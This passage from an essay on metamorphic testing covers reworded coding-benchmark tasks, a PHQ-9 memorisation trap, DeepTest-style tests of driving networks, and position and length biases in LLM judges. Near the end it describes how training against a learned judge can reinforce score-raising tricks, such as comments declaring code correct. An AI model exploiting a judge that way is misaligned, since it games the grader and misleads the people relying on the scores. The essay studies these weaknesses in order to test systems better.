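On LiveCodeBench, the tasks that models solved only after the edit and those they solved only before it nearly cancelled out. With vaguer wording, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 52 of 1,055 tasks and lost 64, so about 11% of its results changed, but its success rate fell by only 1.2 points.

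Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much repetition the task descriptions contain. A HumanEval task is often a single short paragraph, so replacing a precise word with a vague one can remove information that appears nowhere else. LiveCodeBench tasks also include examples, limits and input formats, which often supply what the vague word leaves out. Memorisation may contribute too, because HumanEval is older and has leaked into training data.

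They also argue that some original descriptions contain words that prompt a model to recall a wrong solution, so vaguer wording helps. As evidence, they report that 69 tasks improved for at least two models with vaguer wording, and 27 did with a constraint removed. Chance could produce similar numbers. The ten models had 411 gains from vaguer wording and 294 from removing a constraint. If those gains had fallen at random among the models and tasks, about 58 and 32 tasks would have improved for at least two models. The explanation may still be right for individual tasks, but these counts are weak evidence for it. A control edit, such as an extra blank line, would provide a better baseline.

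The same reasoning applies only partly to reworded instructions. A large change in score can be informative if people have checked that the kind of rewording used preserves meaning, but a change of a few points could come entirely from rewordings that changed the meaning.

### Why the model's own activations cannot define sameness

Checking rewordings by hand is slow, but measuring how much they change a model's activations is not a sound substitute. Treating small changes as proof that the meaning is the same would make the definition of sameness depend on the model under test, and the measurements don't support it either.

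In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) studied small open models answering multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly the activations at each pair of token positions vary together in each layer. Rewordings that preserved the meaning changed these patterns a great deal in the late layers, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. Eliasof cautions that both kinds of edit also changed the wording in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of meaning.

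A more controlled experiment used questions such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" One edit changed "left of" to "right of", which made Bob the correct answer. Another renamed Alice and Bob to Clara and David. Both edits kept the number of tokens the same. Reversing the relation changed a late-layer measure more than renaming did, in 30 sets of questions for one model and 20 for another.

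Part of that difference is built into the measure, which compares how strongly the context is associated with the right answer and with the wrong one. When the right answer switches from Alice to Bob, the two associations trade places in the calculation, so the measure would change sign even if the activations stayed the same. Eliasof acknowledges that the measure includes this switch. Neither experiment provides a distance that could replace a human check of whether two texts mean the same thing.

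### Keeping the name and changing the rule

A tester can keep a familiar name and change the rule behind it, instead of changing the wording and keeping the task. *TEA-Bench-BR* (Estevam, 2026) did this with the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire that adds up nine answers and grades the total by fixed cut-offs. A coding agent had to write the scoring program from a written specification.

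| Version | Name | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | PHQ-9 | Original |
| Trap | PHQ-9 | Altered |
| Synthetic | Invented | Altered, as in the trap |

An agent that relied on memory would use the original cut-offs in the trap version, so we can predict the particular wrong answer it would give, as we can for a model misled by the name `sum_odd`.

Neither of the two Gemma 4 models tested made this mistake. None of the larger model's 48 comparable errors on the altered versions matched the original rules, nor did any of the smaller model's 33. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the errors concerned input types, such as accepting the value `True` as an answer, and remembering the original cut-offs would not cause them. Better evidence is that the larger model solved every trap task when Estevam left the input-type cases out of the scoring.

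This design meets the conditions about as well as ordinary code tests do, so the same reasoning applies fully. The specification defines the right behaviour, and anyone can run the resulting program. Estevam also checked the hidden tests with mutation testing, and they killed all 1,955 non-equivalent mutants of the reference programs, including mutants with the original PHQ-9 cut-offs. The specification stated the new cut-offs explicitly, so the result shows only that memory did not override clear instructions in two models from one family. A specification that mentioned the change only once, or far from the scoring rules, would be a harder test.

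### Images and driving

In 2018, Tian, Pei and colleagues published *DeepTest*, a tool for testing neural networks that steer a car from camera images. It alters the images, for example by changing the brightness, adding rain or fog, or shifting and rotating the picture, and checks whether the steering angle stays about the same. Since more than one angle can be safe, the tool allows some tolerance:

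(*θ* − *θ*ₜ)² ≤ *λ* · MSE.

Here *θ* is the recorded angle for the original image and *θ*ₜ is the angle the network predicts for the altered one. MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses *λ*. Tian and colleagues found thousands of violations in three networks from a public competition.

A violation of DeepTest's relation is convincing only if the alteration leaves the right steering angle unchanged. Darkening an image slightly does, but shifting or rotating it makes the car appear to have drifted or turned within its lane, so the right response is to steer back. For this reason, engineers at NVIDIA had corrected the steering angles when they trained a network on shifted and rotated images two years earlier. On such images, a network could violate DeepTest's relation by steering back correctly, or satisfy it by keeping its old angle and leaving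 the lane.

Rain doesn't change the direction of the road, but it lowers the safe speed, so it is reasonable to expect the same steering but wrong to expect the same speed. *DeepRoad*, also from 2018, used a neural network to generate snowy and rainy versions of road scenes. These look more natural than images made with a simple filter, but the network might also move a lane marking, so someone has to check that it hasn't.

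Zhou and Sun avoided most of these problems in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019). They tested the part of Baidu's Apollo system that finds obstacles from laser scans, which represent the surroundings as a cloud of points. They added random points outside the area where the car could drive and counted the obstacles the system found inside it. The added points don't change which obstacles are inside that area, so the count should not fall. It fell in 2.7% of trials with 10 added points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000, with 1,000 trials for each setting.

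The same reasoning applies fully to a test like Zhou and Sun's, where simple physical facts determine what must stay the same. It applies partly to changes in light and weather, and not at all to shifted or rotated images scored against the original steering angle. A driving simulator can allow more reliable tests because it records where every object is. It can show the same scene at night, or make a matching edit that should change the response, such as adding a pedestrian stepping into the road.

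### Models that judge code or text

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the same reasoning applies fully when the grader judges whether code is correct. Comments and variable names should not affect that grade, and tests can confirm that an edit preserved the program's behaviour. A tester can also plant a bug and check that the grade falls.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues ran such a test on programs in five languages in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). Superficial changes, including new variable names and comments, led every LLM judge they tested to score some programs unfairly high or low. The problem remained when they told the judges to write test cases before scoring.

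However, the correct score depends on what the judge is asked to rate. If it is rating readability, good comments and names should raise the score. If it is asked only for a "quality" score, experimenters have no clear basis for treating changes to comments and names as irrelevant.

When a language model judges two prose answers, swapping their order should never change its verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) with pairs of answers to 80 questions.

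| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Always preferred the first answer | Always preferred the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Both answers in each pair came from GPT-3.5 and were often about equally good, which could explain some inconsistency. But a judge that guessed in close cases would favour each position about equally often. All three judges favoured the first far more often, so the order itself influenced their verdicts.

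In the same study, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward length. They took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a reworded copy of the list that added no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. Newer models have replaced all three judges, so the rates are out of date, but the same test works on any judge.

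Edits that rarely occur in ordinary text deserve more attention when the system being tested is a learned judge. If developers train a model to earn high scores from the judge, training can reinforce any feature that raises the score, including repeated lists or comments that declare the code correct. An odd edit that wrongly raises the score today could then become common in the text the judge grades.

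The same reasoning applies only partly to models that judge prose. Answer order and plain repetition are safe to test because almost all reasonable standards agree on how to treat them. But tone, layout and word choice are often part of what makes a text good, so a model that changes its verdict after a stylistic edit may be correct.
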